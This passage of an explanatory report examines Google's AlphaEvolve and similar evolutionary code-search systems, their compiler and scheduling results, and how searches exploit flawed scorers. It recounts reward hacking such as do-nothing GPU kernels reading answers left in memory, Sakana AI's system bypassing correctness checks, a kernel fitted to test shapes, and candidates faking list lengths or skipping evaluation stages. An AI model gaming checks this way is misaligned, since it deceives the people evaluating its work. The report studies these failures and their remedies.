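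Engineers can also read and edit the rule like any other code, whereas a neural network needs special software inside the compiler and has to be retrained when it goes out of date. In the talk, Chen and colleagues called the rule "production ready", but neither the talk nor the later paper states that Google has released software compiled with it.

### Speed, registers and XLA

Magellan's other results are weaker. Each compares an evolved heuristic with one or more designed by people:

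| Task | What the scorer measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inlining for speed | Performance of Clang, LLVM's compiler for C and C++ | 0.61% faster |
| Register allocation | Performance of a large search workload | 0.15% slower |
| Graph rewriting in XLA | Cost according to a formula | 7% better |
| Auto-sharding in XLA | Cost according to a contest's formula | Comparable to the top entries |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search for faster inlining stalled at 2.4% slower than LLVM's standard heuristic. With the newer Gemini 3 Pro, it had only matched that heuristic after about a week of testing. It beat the heuristic only when the team gave Gemini 3 Pro the older model's best rule as a seed program. The researchers report no tests on programs other than Clang.

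Derek (2026), a contributor to the online discussion group comp.compilers, objected that the paper gives results to two decimal places without error bars. The objection matters most here because running times vary between measurements, and a gain of 0.61% could lie within that variation. He was wrong to claim that the language model had merely selected tuning parameters. The model wrote the rule's logic, and a separate program, in the runs that used one, adjusted the numbers.

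Register allocation decides which values a program keeps in the processor's registers. The standard heuristic uses an elaborate formula to prioritize them. The evolved one gives them all the same priority, so the compiler takes them in the order they arrive. Chen and colleagues say it matches the standard heuristic. If so, the formula made almost no difference on this workload, and a simpler compiler would do as well.

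The XLA work covered graph rewriting, which chooses between equivalent ways to write a calculation, and auto-sharding, which decides how to divide a neural network among many chips without running out of memory. Both scorers calculated a cost instead of running the compiled program. For auto-sharding, the team followed the rules of a public contest, using five problems for the search and 20 private, held-out ones for the evaluation. In their October 2025 talk, Chen and colleagues said that the heuristic ranked fourth among 20 teams at that point and that nobody had yet tested the XLA results in the full compiler.

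## How search finds faults in a scorer

Most of the scorers described so far were approximations. Google's teams used a simulator in place of a data center, random inputs in place of all inputs, and a cost formula in place of a compiled program. An approximation can be good enough to compare a few carefully made designs and still fail when a search runs thousands of candidates through it.

The reason is selection. A candidate's score mixes the real quality of the program with any error in the measurement:

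score = true quality + scoring error

AlphaEvolve keeps candidates with high scores, and a scoring error in a candidate's favor raises its score just as a real improvement does. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 benefits from a gap in the test. An engineer who tries five designs has about a 0.5% chance of hitting the gap, while a search that tries 5,000 has about a 99% chance. AlphaEvolve then uses the high-scoring candidate in later prompts, so its descendants are likely to benefit from the same gap.

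Ordinary measurement noise has a similar but milder effect. If 1,000 kernels are equally fast and each timing typically varies by about 1%, the best timing will be about 3% better than the average. The apparent gain disappears when the team times the winner again.

Now take a scorer that computes the right answer with trusted code, runs the candidate, and compares the two results. The system may give the candidate the same memory that the trusted code has just used, with the right answer still in it. A candidate that does nothing then passes:

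| Candidate | Time | Apparent speedup | Where the output comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed program | 1 ms | 1× | The candidate's own calculation |
| Real improvement | 0.8 ms | 1.25× | The candidate's own calculation |
| Empty program | 0.01 ms | 100× | Left over from the trusted code |

The search would rank the empty program above the real improvement. This has happened in KernelBench, a set of 250 problems for testing how well language models write GPU kernels. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists do-nothing kernels among the common patterns of reward hacking. Selection can produce such kernels without any intent to cheat, although the term "reward hacking" suggests intent.

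A faulty scorer can accept a program that gives wrong results, reward one that works well only on the test cases, or reward a correct program for improving the wrong quantity.

### A wrong program accepted

The best-known case resembles AlphaEvolve's work on kernels. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels for NVIDIA GPUs. Sakana AI reported speeding up 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52×. Some operations ran at least 50 times faster than in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

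Outside analysts could not confirm the speedups that Sakana AI claimed for its AI CUDA Engineer. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), an article on the technology site Hackster, the company then admitted that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". The exploit let the system avoid the correctness check altogether in a number of cases.

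The admission doesn't make every reported speedup false. If only a few kernels avoided the check, the median speedup would hardly change. The largest speedups deserve the most suspicion, because selection favors the largest errors. Physical limits offer a quick test. A kernel that must move 1 GB through memory that carries 2 TB per second needs at least 0.5 ms, so a reported time of 0.01 ms proves that something is wrong.

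A scorer can also run its check as planned and still miss wrong results. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, planted 10,303 faults in correct kernels for 188 KernelBench problems. For 7,384 of the faults, they found a valid input that exposed the error. KernelBench's official check, which uses five random inputs per problem, missed 1,248 of these, or 16.9%. The share varied greatly with the kind of fault:

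| Kind of fault | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A plus sign becomes a minus sign | 8.7% |
| Indexing | The kernel swaps rows and columns | 14.4% |
| Semantic | The kernel breaks ties the wrong way | 14.9% |
| Boundary | The kernel skips a partly filled last block | 22.9% |
| Synchronization | Threads don't wait for each other | 27.8% |
| Precision | The kernel keeps running totals in 16 bits | 78.6% |

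Precision faults often go undetected because the check has to allow for some rounding error. One problem uses softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The list has 393,216 entries, so the average share is about 0.0000025. The check accepts errors of up to 0.01, so a kernel that returned only zeros would pass.

Du and colleagues chose the faults by fixed rules, without regard to speed. The figure could be worse than their 16.9% for a search that rewards speed, because lowering precision is a common way to make a kernel faster and the check misses precision faults most often.

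AlphaEvolve itself has exploited weak checks in mathematics. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 problems and observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon". Some scorers tested a condition, such as a function never going below zero, only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. Others relied on answers from cheap and unreliable language models.

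An invented example shows how a test at separate points can fail. Suppose a scorer checks that a function is not negative at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = −sin²(10πx)

is zero at all of these points and negative everywhere between them, so it passes. A grid ten times finer would catch this function but miss −sin²(100πx).

The scorer can rule out negative values between the tested points if it has a limit on how steep the function is. Suppose the slope never exceeds L in either direction and neighboring points are d apart. No place on the line is more than d/2 from a tested point, so the function can fall at most Ld/2 below the nearest tested value. If every tested value is at least Ld/2, the function can't be negative anywhere. With L = 2 and d = 0.1, the scorer would have to require at least 0.1 instead of 0 at each point.

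### A program fitted to the test cases

KernelBench's standard inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, so they are a poor test of ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In *KernelBench-Verified*, an audit by researchers at Meta and Stanford, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a ReLU kernel by GPT-5.5 that returned its input unchanged when the input had the shape used in the test. The kernel gave the right answer on every test input and appeared to be 374 times faster than PyTorch.

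In the audit, seven language models each wrote five kernels per problem without feedback, and the researchers kept the fastest correct one. This wasn't an evolutionary search, but the prompts described the test inputs, so a model could tailor its code to them on the first attempt.

In systems research, a program can be valid in every case and still score well only because it fits the test data. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of search to 11 problems, mostly with OpenEvolve, an open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve. In one problem, a job has to meet a deadline using cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. When the search used only one pattern of machine availability, the resulting rule did worse on other patterns.

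In their main experiment on this problem, Cheng and colleagues ran the search on 30% of the recorded data and then tested the winner on the whole set. The winner saved 7% more on average than the best published rule. The whole set apparently included the 30%, so the figure covers both data used in the search and new data.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, measured how well such gains carry over. They recorded 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, with 100 rounds of search per run. Ten of the 16 tasks came from programming contests that have both public and private tests. In 30 cases, they took programs that had improved on the public tests and scored them on the private ones. The private score rose in nine, fell in nine and did not change in 12. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests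 and another lost 1,610.

The same study found that the most common edits during the search adjusted numerical constants. Edits that replaced a core algorithm, or added or removed an external library, were more likely to raise the score but were much rarer. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

To compare the search's later progress with ordinary tuning, the researchers took 15 programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and let a standard optimizer adjust their constants, with 24 trials per program. In 13 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the entire run.

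Tuned constants could plausibly cause overfitting, because a program with many of them can match the peculiarities of its test cases. Pelleriti and colleagues did not test whether constants caused the losses on the private tests. By this reasoning, though, the Borg rule looks fairly safe, because its published formula has no tuned constants and so has little room to fit particular snapshots of Google's data centers.

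### A correct program that improves the wrong quantity

A speedup depends on the program it is measured against. KernelBench ran PyTorch in its default 32-bit mode, which doesn't use the GPU's fastest circuits for matrix multiplication. A single setting turns them on with very little loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues enabled this setting and added tests with different inputs. The average speedup of GPT-5.5, the best model, then fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

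The new baseline usually mattered more than the new tests:

| Problems | Original speedup | With one change | With both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.37× | 1.17× (new tests) | 0.90× |
| Chains of operations | 1.67× | 0.88× (new baseline) | 0.85× |

Most of the lost speedup on chains of operations therefore came from kernels that were correct but had been compared with a slow version of PyTorch. GPT-5.5 still achieved a 1.63× speedup on these chains in a 16-bit format, for which PyTorch uses the fast circuits by default, so the audit doesn't show that language models can't write fast kernels.

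The original benchmark also did not account for memory use. In the audit, 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels had higher peak memory use than PyTorch. A scorer that measures only time would count a faster kernel as an improvement even if it used too much memory to run alongside the rest of a model.

Even a real kernel speedup may do little to speed up the whole program. The tiling rule for Gemini's training, for example, made the kernel much faster but the whole run only slightly faster. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) points out that earlier studies measured the quality of generated kernels but not the share of a real model's running time that they could affect.

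When a scorer combines several measurements, its weights can favor the wrong trade. In another problem from Cheng and colleagues, the program reorders a table so that a language model can reuse more of its work from one row to the next. The score was

0.5 × h + 0.5 × 1/(1 + t)

where h is the share of the text that the model can reuse and t is the time the reordering takes. If t is in seconds, cutting it from 1 second to almost nothing adds about 0.25 to the score. Raising h by 50 percentage points adds the same amount. On a large table, the lost reuse could cost far more than the second saved. The winning program happened to keep h about the same while running three times faster, but the formula did not require this.

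A substitute goal can still be useful during a search. For a problem about cylinders that all touch each other, Georgiev and colleagues got better results from a score based on the distances between cylinders than they expected from a count of touching cylinders. The distance-based score gave partial credit for near misses, but a final arrangement has to pass the original test.

### What each remedy covers

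Four common remedies address different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | Wrong program accepted | Program fitted to the tests | Wrong quantity improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer isolated from the candidate | Protects the answers, the clock and the checks | Helps if it also hides the test cases | No help |
| Randomized inputs | Exposes faults that the inputs trigger | Defeats memorized answers, but not reliance on the range of inputs | No help |
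| Held-out data | Helps if the new cases trigger the fault and the check notices | The main remedy | No help |
| Exact verification | The main remedy | Rules out wrong output on new cases, but not poor performance | No help |

Isolating the candidate from the trusted code would have prevented the do-nothing kernel from passing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) notes that KernelBench ran the trusted code first, so a candidate could pick up the answer left in memory. A scorer can prevent this by running the two in separate processes or overwriting the memory between runs. Isolation also has to cover every stage of the test. When Cheng and colleagues evolved a program to detect failures in groups of AI agents, some candidates skipped one stage of the evaluation and still scored highly.

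Randomized inputs expose a fault only if they include values that trigger it. More numbers between 0 and 1 would never expose the faulty ReLU kernel, since it fails only on negative numbers. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran each kernel on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. They also reduced the permitted error from 0.01 to 0.001. Du and colleagues calculated that these changes together raised the share of planted faults caught by 8.5 percentage points, with 4.5 points coming from the stricter error limit. But the inputs always kept the same shape, so the tests could not reveal a kernel that mishandled a partly filled block.

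More extreme inputs can cause the opposite mistake, which is rejecting a correct kernel. With very large numbers of mixed sign, the rounding differences between two correct kernels can exceed the permitted error. Du and colleagues rebuilt a published method that generates inputs over a huge range, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times. They did better with two inputs chosen for each problem, usually one ordinary random input and one aimed at likely faults. These caught 98% of the planted faults, and 94.8% of faults the researchers hadn't used to choose the inputs.

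Held-out data loses its value once it influences the search. If a team reruns the search until a winner passes the held-out cases, those cases have become part of the selection. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model that learns which hidden tests it failed could adjust its code to those tests without fixing the underlying error.

Cheng and colleagues recommend broad and varied tests. This is compatible with Georgiev and colleagues' finding that programs generalized better when AlphaEvolve had less data, because Georgiev's team limited the earlier solutions that the models saw, not the range of the tests. In one search, the team scored each construction on many large prime numbers, so a trick that worked for only a few primes would have scored poorly.

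Exact verification can remove doubt about correctness, but it isn't always practical. In one search, AlphaEvolve looked for small sets that contain a line in every direction. For one three-dimensional construction, Google's Deep Think system wrote a proof and a formula for the size of the set. Another Google system, AlphaProof, then translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In four dimensions, the proofs were too difficult for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians had no exact formula to compare predicted sizes with computed ones, so they checked the proofs by hand.

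None of these remedies helps when the scorer measures the wrong quantity. Held-out cases only make the measurement of that quantity more reliable, and a proof of correctness doesn't show whether the goal was the right one. The team has to change what it measures, for instance by using a fair baseline, recording memory as well as time, or timing the whole program instead of one kernel.

### Failures that Google has published

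Google has published no such failure for the Borg rule, the Gemini kernel or the TPU circuit, but that doesn't show whether any occurred. A team that found a gap in its scorer would normally fix it and repeat the search, and a short account of the final result would have little reason to mention this. There may also have been few gaps to find, because the Borg and tiling rules are largely correct by construction, although this doesn't prevent the other two failures. The TPU scorer may have measured the wrong quantity, if it counted bits that the synthesis tools would have deleted anyway.

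Google researchers have been more open about problems in related work, such as the incomplete lookup-table test in the encryption project and the cache-policy gains that faded in longer simulations. Adam Zsolt Wagner co-wrote the mathematics paper and also worked on the AlphaEvolve white paper, so people close to the infrastructure work knew that the system could exploit a weak scorer.

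## What people checked before release

A better scorer lets fewer bad programs through, but somebody still has to examine the winning program and decide what to do with it. Checking correctness means making sure the program never gives a wrong or invalid result. Deciding whether to release it also requires judging whether the gain is worth the risk and future maintenance. For example, a program that ranked options at random could pass the correctness check, because Borg's placements would still be valid, but nobody should release it.

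### The checks on record

Google's accounts describe these checks on the winning programs:

| Result | Who checked | What they checked | Method | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center scheduling rule | The white paper's team | Whether it packs jobs better than the old rule | Simulation with newer data, then measurements across the fleet | Who reviewed the code and who approved the release |
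| Tiling rule for Gemini's kernel | The white paper's team | Speed on new input shapes | Held-out test | Any comparison of numerical results; who approved the release |
| TPU arithmetic circuit, 2025 | TPU designers | Whether the circuit still works correctly | "Robust verification methods" | Which methods, and their results |
| Attention kernel | "Human experts" | Whether the code is correct for all possible inputs | Not stated | The experts' reasoning; whether anyone uses the kernel |
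| TPU circuit, 2026 | Nobody named | Not stated | Not stated | Every check, and which circuit it is |
| Spanner compaction rule | Nobody named | Not stated | Not stated | Every check |
| Cache policy, probably Policy62 | The research team | Whether it suits real hardware, and whether the gain lasts | Manual check and longer simulations | Any review by chip designers |
| Inlining rule, probably behind the compiler figure | The research team | Program size, and how the rule works | Tests on later versions and other programs; analysis of the code | Any review for release; whether Google released it |

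The first four rows come from the white paper by Novikov and colleagues, the inlining row from Chen and colleagues, and the cache row from the *ArchAgent* study. The one-year update by Novikov and colleagues mentions no checks for the Spanner rule or the 2026 circuit.

In the white paper, Google mentions experts confirming correctness for only two results, the 2025 circuit and the attention kernel. Using experts' time on these was reasonable because AlphaEvolve could have produced a circuit or kernel that gave wrong answers. For the scheduling and tiling rules, Google relied on the surrounding software to allow only valid choices.

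None of the accounts names a person or group that approved a release, or a minimum gain that a change had to reach. The account of the scheduling rule comes closest, since Novikov and colleagues write that they released the rule after observing that it outperformed the one in production. They don't say how large the advantage had to be or whether Borg's engineers had to agree.

A correctness check isn't enough to decide whether to release a program. Experts confirmed that the attention kernel's code was correct, but Google doesn't claim to have put it into production. In register allocation, the evolved rule was 0.15% slower than the standard one but much simpler, and a team can't determine by proof whether the simplicity is worth the lost speed.

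Two books by Google engineers describe how the company normally handles changes. According to *Software Engineering at Google* (2020), another engineer reviews essentially every change before it enters the shared code. Reviewers have to agree that the code does what its author claims, belongs in that part of the codebase, and follows the company's style for the language. One person can often give all three approvals. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes releases that begin on a few machines in one data center. Engineers watch those machines for a set time, then extend the release to the whole data center and later to the others.

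Both books are older than AlphaEvolve, and no published account confirms that Google followed these practices for any result in the table. Google probably did follow them for the scheduling and tiling rules, which are ordinary code in systems that many teams depend on. Borg's engineers had also tested an earlier settings change on a single cell before releasing it more widely. But an ordinary code review might not have added much, because a reviewer can confirm in a few minutes that the seven-line scheduling rule computes what it appears to and still not know whether the rule is good for a data center.

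### Why Google preferred code to a neural network

Google could instead have scheduled jobs with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, for instance by placing jobs in a simulator and receiving a reward when it packs them well. This produces a large set of numerical weights rather than a formula. Novikov and colleagues write that they chose AlphaEvolve because its code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy.

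The AlphaEvolve paper gives no figures for the performance claim. It doesn't describe the neural network, how long it was trained, or whether the comparison took place in the simulator or on real machines. Google DeepMind's announcement (2025) lists the same four practical advantages, but credits them to human-readable code in general.

Sequoia Capital's summary of its interview with Pushmeet Kohli says that engineers prefer interpretable code to neural networks "even with slightly lower performance", so the evolved rule may have been chosen even if it wasn't the best at packing.

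The only published comparison of this kind at Google is for compilers, where evolved code and neural networks performed nearly equally well. Google was already using a neural network for inlining, so it doesn't consider all such networks unfit for production. Chen and colleagues write that it is unclear which properties, if any, make evolved code competitive with neural networks at finding good policies. They also warn against equating short code with maintainable code, since a rule that had to balance size against speed might not stay short.

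The practical advantages are easier to assess because they follow from the scheduling formula, −(c + m + m/c + c/m), where c and m are the shares of a machine's free CPU and memory that a job would take.

Debugging is simple. An engineer who wants to know why machine B in the earlier example ranked last can use a pocket calculator to find that most of the penalty came from the mismatch between CPU and memory. If a neural network had ranked the machines, the engineer could repeat the calculation but would find it harder to say which consideration caused the result.

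The formula is also predictable. If a machine's free memory (m) changes by 1%, each term that contains m changes by about 1% and c doesn't change, so the score changes by at most about 1%. A small error in Borg's data therefore can't produce a very different score, although it can still reverse the order of two machines with nearly equal scores. Engineers can test a neural network for sudden jumps, but they can rarely rule them out with such simple algebra.

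Computing the rule takes four divisions, three additions and a change of sign. Deploying it requires no file of weights or special software to run them, which is useful in a scheduler that rates many machines for each job.

There are other ways to get readable rules. *Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2024) agrees that schedulers based on reinforcement learning are hard to put into practice, and proposes training a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, on the choices a neural network makes. The tree shows where the network's advantage comes from, and engineers can adjust it for unusual cases. Google doesn't say whether it tried anything similar.

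### What reading can show, and what takes measurement

A reviewer can learn several things from the scheduling formula without running it. Its only inputs are the CPU and memory the job needs and the CPU and memory free on the machine, so the score can't depend on who owns the job or what time it is. The formula uses only the shares of free CPU and memory that the job would take, so doubling both the job's needs and the free capacity doesn't change the score. Swapping CPU and memory doesn't change it either, so the rule treats a surplus of CPU the same as a surplus of memory, even if one costs Google more. The reviewer can also see the possible division by zero.

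The reviewer can use these observations to come up with good questions, but not to predict how much capacity the rule recovers, because that depends on the jobs that arrive. The reviewer also can't use them to predict which machine Borg will choose, since Borg combines the rule with other objectives.

Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, describe code that looked sensible but had a weakness whose size could only be found by measuring it. They used a language model to evolve rules for filling a batch on a GPU. Requests arrive one at a time, and the rule has to accept or reject each without knowing how many more will come. The old rule accepted requests in order of arrival until the batch was full. The researchers ran the search on two days of request data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and tested the best rules on data from five later days.

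When the search rewarded average performance, the resulting rule predicted how many requests were still to come and held places open for valuable ones. If the stream ended early, those places could stay empty. Someone reading the rule could easily approve of it and might notice this risk, but would need data to know how often places stayed empty. The evolved rules did worse than the old one on 7.5% of the test streams, mostly short ones.

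An average can hide such losses. Suppose a new rule improves 95 streams by 10 points each and makes five worse by 20 points each. The average gain is 8.5 points, but anyone who depends on one of the five is worse off. Karimi and colleagues therefore ran the old and new rules on the same streams, took the difference for each, and averaged the worst 5% of the differences. In the example, that average is a loss of 20 points. If the worst 5% show an average gain, the overall average must be a gain too.

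They then compared searches with different goals, with five runs for each:

| Rule | Average gain over the old rule | Streams that got worse | Average change in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved for the average | 29.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% worse |
| Evolved for the average, with difficult streams added | 39.0% | 10.4% | 12.2% worse |
| Evolved for the worst 5% | 12.3% | Under 0.01% | 6.0% better |
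| Designed by people to be robust | 6.2% | None | 2.4% better |

Adding difficult cases to the search didn't help, because the score was still an average and large gains elsewhere could outweigh the losses.

All four rules are valid, so a correctness check doesn't help in choosing between them. Someone who mainly wants a busy GPU might release the second. Someone who has promised every customer reliable service would prefer the third, which gives up more than half of the average gain to avoid nearly all the losses. Google has published only an average for the Borg rule, so outsiders can't tell what tradeoff the team accepted, or whether it faced one.

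### Evolved rules that experts could read but not explain

Google's argument for code depends on the assumption that people who can read a rule can also understand it. Herrmann and Pallez, scheduling specialists at French public research institutes, tested this assumption in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025). They studied rules from FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, and from a similar system called EoH. FunSearch's developers had claimed that its programs "tend to be interpretable", and bin packing was one of their main examples.

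The problem is simpler than Borg's. Items with a single size dimension arrive one by one, and a rule puts each into a bin, to use as few bins as possible. Herrmann and Pallez applied a strict test of interpretability. They asked whether someone could have predicted from the code that the rule would beat best fit, which puts each item into the fullest bin that can hold it.

They worked through the code by hand, simplified it where they could, and ran experiments where reading the code wasn't enough. One FunSearch rule, c12, handles items of size 20 to 100 in bins of size 150. It lists 11 conditions on the space left after placing the item, several of which never affect the outcome. In practice, c12 uses a bin if the item would leave at most 7 units free. Otherwise it uses a bin where the item would leave more than 21 units free, opening a new one if necessary.

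If an item of size 60 arrives when the open bins have 75 and 130 units free, best fit puts it in the first bin. That leaves 15 units, which no later item can use because every item is at least 20. The evolved rule puts it in the second bin and leaves 70 units, enough for many later items. Herrmann and Pallez found that c12 used about 2% fewer bins than best fit when there were enough items, but did worse with fewer than 90 because too few arrived to fill the spaces it had kept open.

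A second FunSearch rule, c14, was much harder. For an item of size s and a bin with b units free out of c, it starts from

(b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³

c14 reverses the sign of a bin's score unless the item fills the bin exactly, then subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list. A bin's score therefore depends on its neighbor, for no obvious reason. Herrmann and Pallez couldn't work out the effect from the code, so they ran c14 on 50,000 items and compared its choices with those of worst fit, which picks the emptiest open bin. c14 mostly made the same choices, but it opened a new bin when worst fit would have left less than about 20 units free, a threshold that appears nowhere in the code. They conclude that they had to study c14 as if it were a black box.

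They then used what they had learned to write their own rule, which has two adjustable thresholds, one for a tight fit and one for the space that a looser fit must leave. On the item sizes for which FunSearch had evolved its rules, the new rule used 0.71% fewer bins than c12 and 0.12% fewer than c14. Tuning it took minutes on a laptop, while FunSearch had needed millions of queries to a language model.

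The comparison slightly favors the researchers, who chose the best thresholds separately for each distribution of item sizes. They also admit that it helped to know in advance that something better than best fit existed. They knew this from FunSearch, so the search was useful even where the code it produced was hard to understand.

The study's criticism of c14 applies only partly to the Borg rule. Both are short formulas, and a short formula can still be hard to understand. But the Borg rule evaluates one machine at a time, and each of its terms has a plain meaning, so a reader can predict how it will rank two machines. Nobody could easily do that with c14 and two bins.

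The Borg rule does less well on the stricter test. Its formula gives no clear reason to expect it would beat Google's previous rule, and it is debatable whether favoring roomy machines helps at all. Herrmann and Pallez could explain c12's success because they knew no item was smaller than 20. Google hasn't published the equivalent facts about its jobs, so only Google's engineers could repeat that part of the analysis for the Borg rule.

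The study also suggests an easy check that Google doesn't report. Engineers could remove c + m, the formula's preference for roomy machines, keep only the two mismatch terms, and rerun the simulator. If the shorter rule recovered as much capacity, the preference would be unnecessary. If it recovered less, they would know the preference matters and could look for the reason.

### Human judgment before the search

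People influence the result long before they have a winning program to review. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months. They interviewed the mathematicians, read their messages to the development team and logged their experiments. The mathematicians started more than 2,300 experiments, an average of about 210 each.

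Most participants began without a finished goal. They typed a brief description, let an AI assistant draft the seed program and scorer, and corrected the draft after a quick test. In one participant's records, a series of short, slightly different experiments on the same problem comes before any that ran for several days. Bäuerle and colleagues call this process intentmaking, because people find out what they want by seeing what the system does with their first attempt.

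A search can depend heavily on a detail of the scorer. In one exchange, a participant was looking for a small number of planes that together cut every edge of a shape, but the search had stalled because candidates got no credit for coming close. The participant suggested giving partial scores to candidates that cut most of the edges, but warned that cutting 99% of them is a very different problem from cutting all of them. The team then proposed a heavy penalty for missed edges, so that the search could try incomplete solutions but would still favor complete ones.

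The size of the penalty determines which candidates score highest. Suppose a solution loses one point for each plane and w points for each percent of the edges it misses. A complete solution with six planes scores −6. One with five planes that misses 1% of the edges scores −5 − w, so it beats the complete solution whenever w is less than 1. Someone who understands the problem has to choose w, and running the search longer won't reveal a bad choice.

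The mathematicians also spent much of their time closing loopholes. In one case, a candidate program defined a new kind of list that reported a false length. An AI critic looked for known loopholes before each experiment and caught many, but new ones still appeared during the search. One participant said that when an experiment seemed to be going well, it was often cheating.

The study also complicates the argument for readable code. Some of the evolved programs had more than 1,000 lines, and the participants rarely tried to judge an experiment by reading them. They looked at score charts, pictures of the mathematical objects and short AI-written summaries. This was sensible in mathematics, where a person can often check the object without understanding the program that found it. An engineer who releases a program can't do the same, because the program itself will run on cases nobody has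 seen yet.

Bäuerle and colleagues work at Google DeepMind and were evaluating their own interface with participants who had ample computing resources. The researchers caution that their findings may not apply to fields where results are harder to verify. Infrastructure teams usually start with a clearer number to improve, such as a kernel's running time, so they may need fewer attempts. But they still have to work out what the number doesn't measure, as the encryption team discovered when its scorer failed to test a whole lookup table. Google hasn't said how many versions of the scorer came before any of its production results.

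### Who decides among Google's customers

Customers who use AlphaEvolve through Google Cloud make these decisions themselves. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius list four steps, and in the last one the customer deploys the optimized algorithm "directly into your production workloads and infrastructure". Their list has no step for review, although Google Cloud's detailed guides recommend both a held-out test and a thorough review. A customer who read only the list could easily assume that the top-scoring program is ready to release.

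The same post quotes a customer with a stricter view. Dmitrii Batkovich, a director of engineering at JetBrains, which makes software for writing and testing code, says that "engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision", and that AlphaEvolve only narrows the search space.

JetBrains' own account, *How we use AlphaEvolve to make complex IDE algorithms faster* (2026), describes two evolved candidates that beat the original code on a fast, artificial benchmark. When engineers measured both in the complete IDE, only one made a difference that users would notice. The other took about 17.5 seconds, essentially the same as the original code. A team that relied on the benchmark alone could have released either one as an improvement.

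When JetBrains published its account in May 2026, it still had to validate the successful candidate in the product. Two months later, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius credited AlphaEvolve with improving the performance of the company's IDEs by 15–20%, but they did not say whether the figure came from a benchmark, the complete IDE or a released version.

Among the other customers in the post, Kinaxis, which makes supply-chain software, reports gains from "early testing" on benchmark data, and the chip company Infineon mentions initial experiments. Coolblue, an online retailer, gives unusual detail about its scorer, which combined the accuracy of sales forecasts for the next seven days and the next 28. The scorer also strictly penalized forecasts that were too low, because the retailer needs enough stock. The post doesn't say who at Coolblue reviewed the winning program or whether the program now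 places real orders.

InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* points out that every performance figure in the announcement comes from Google or its customers, with no independent benchmarks.

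## Production effects the scorers did not measure

A program can pass every check before release and still have effects that nobody looked for. Suppose a delivery company chooses its routes from a map that shows only distances. The shortest route may have an expensive toll. Roadworks may begin after the company buys the map. And if the company sends all its vans down a quiet street, the street will no longer be quiet. Effects in use can fall outside a program's score in the same three ways:

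1. Unmeasured quantity. The scorer never counted something that matters, such as the toll.
2. Changed conditions. The world changed after somebody recorded the data, as it did when the roadworks began.
3. Feedback. The program itself changed the conditions in which it works, as the vans did.

A little notation makes the distinction exact. Let V(p, D) be the real value of program p under conditions D, and h(p, D) its score. D₀ stands for the recorded conditions, D₁ for today's conditions if the old program had stayed in use, and D₂ for today's actual conditions. The gap between value in use and score is then

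V(p, D₂) − h(p, D₀) = [V(p, D₀) − h(p, D₀)] + [V(p, D₁) − V(p, D₀)] + [V(p, D₂) − V(p, D₁)]

The brackets represent the unmeasured quantity, the changed conditions and the feedback, in that order. Nobody can observe D₁ once the new program is running, so distinguishing feedback from ordinary change requires an experiment or an estimate.

The table below also shows how strong the evidence is for each effect. "Documented" means Google has reported the effect for a program that AlphaEvolve produced. "Measured in similar systems" means researchers observed the effect elsewhere, or in the same system before it ran the evolved program. "Inferred" means the effect follows from how the program works, but nobody has published a measurement.

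| Possible effect | Kind | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs on one machine slow each other down | Unmeasured quantity | Measured in similar systems; inferred for the evolved rule |
| Less room for failures and sudden load, or fewer empty machines | Unmeasured quantity | Inferred |
| Slower reads or fuller disks in Spanner, in exchange for fewer writes | Unmeasured quantity | Inferred |
| A rule suits the workload less well as the workload changes | Changed conditions | Measured in similar systems |
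| Placements leave different gaps for later jobs | Feedback | Inferred |
| Users change what they request | Feedback | Measured in similar systems; inferred for the evolved rule |
| Borg's automatic estimates change | Feedback | Inferred |
| Gemini speeds up the training of later Gemini models | Feedback | Documented |
| Later models make AlphaEvolve better | Feedback | Inferred |
| Small costs build up over repeated searches | Feedback | Inferred |

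### Jobs that slow each other down

The evolved scheduling rule is based only on CPU and memory. It does not account for the cache and the connection to main memory that a processor's cores share. A job that reads a lot of data can push other jobs' data out of the cache, and those jobs then have to wait for main memory.

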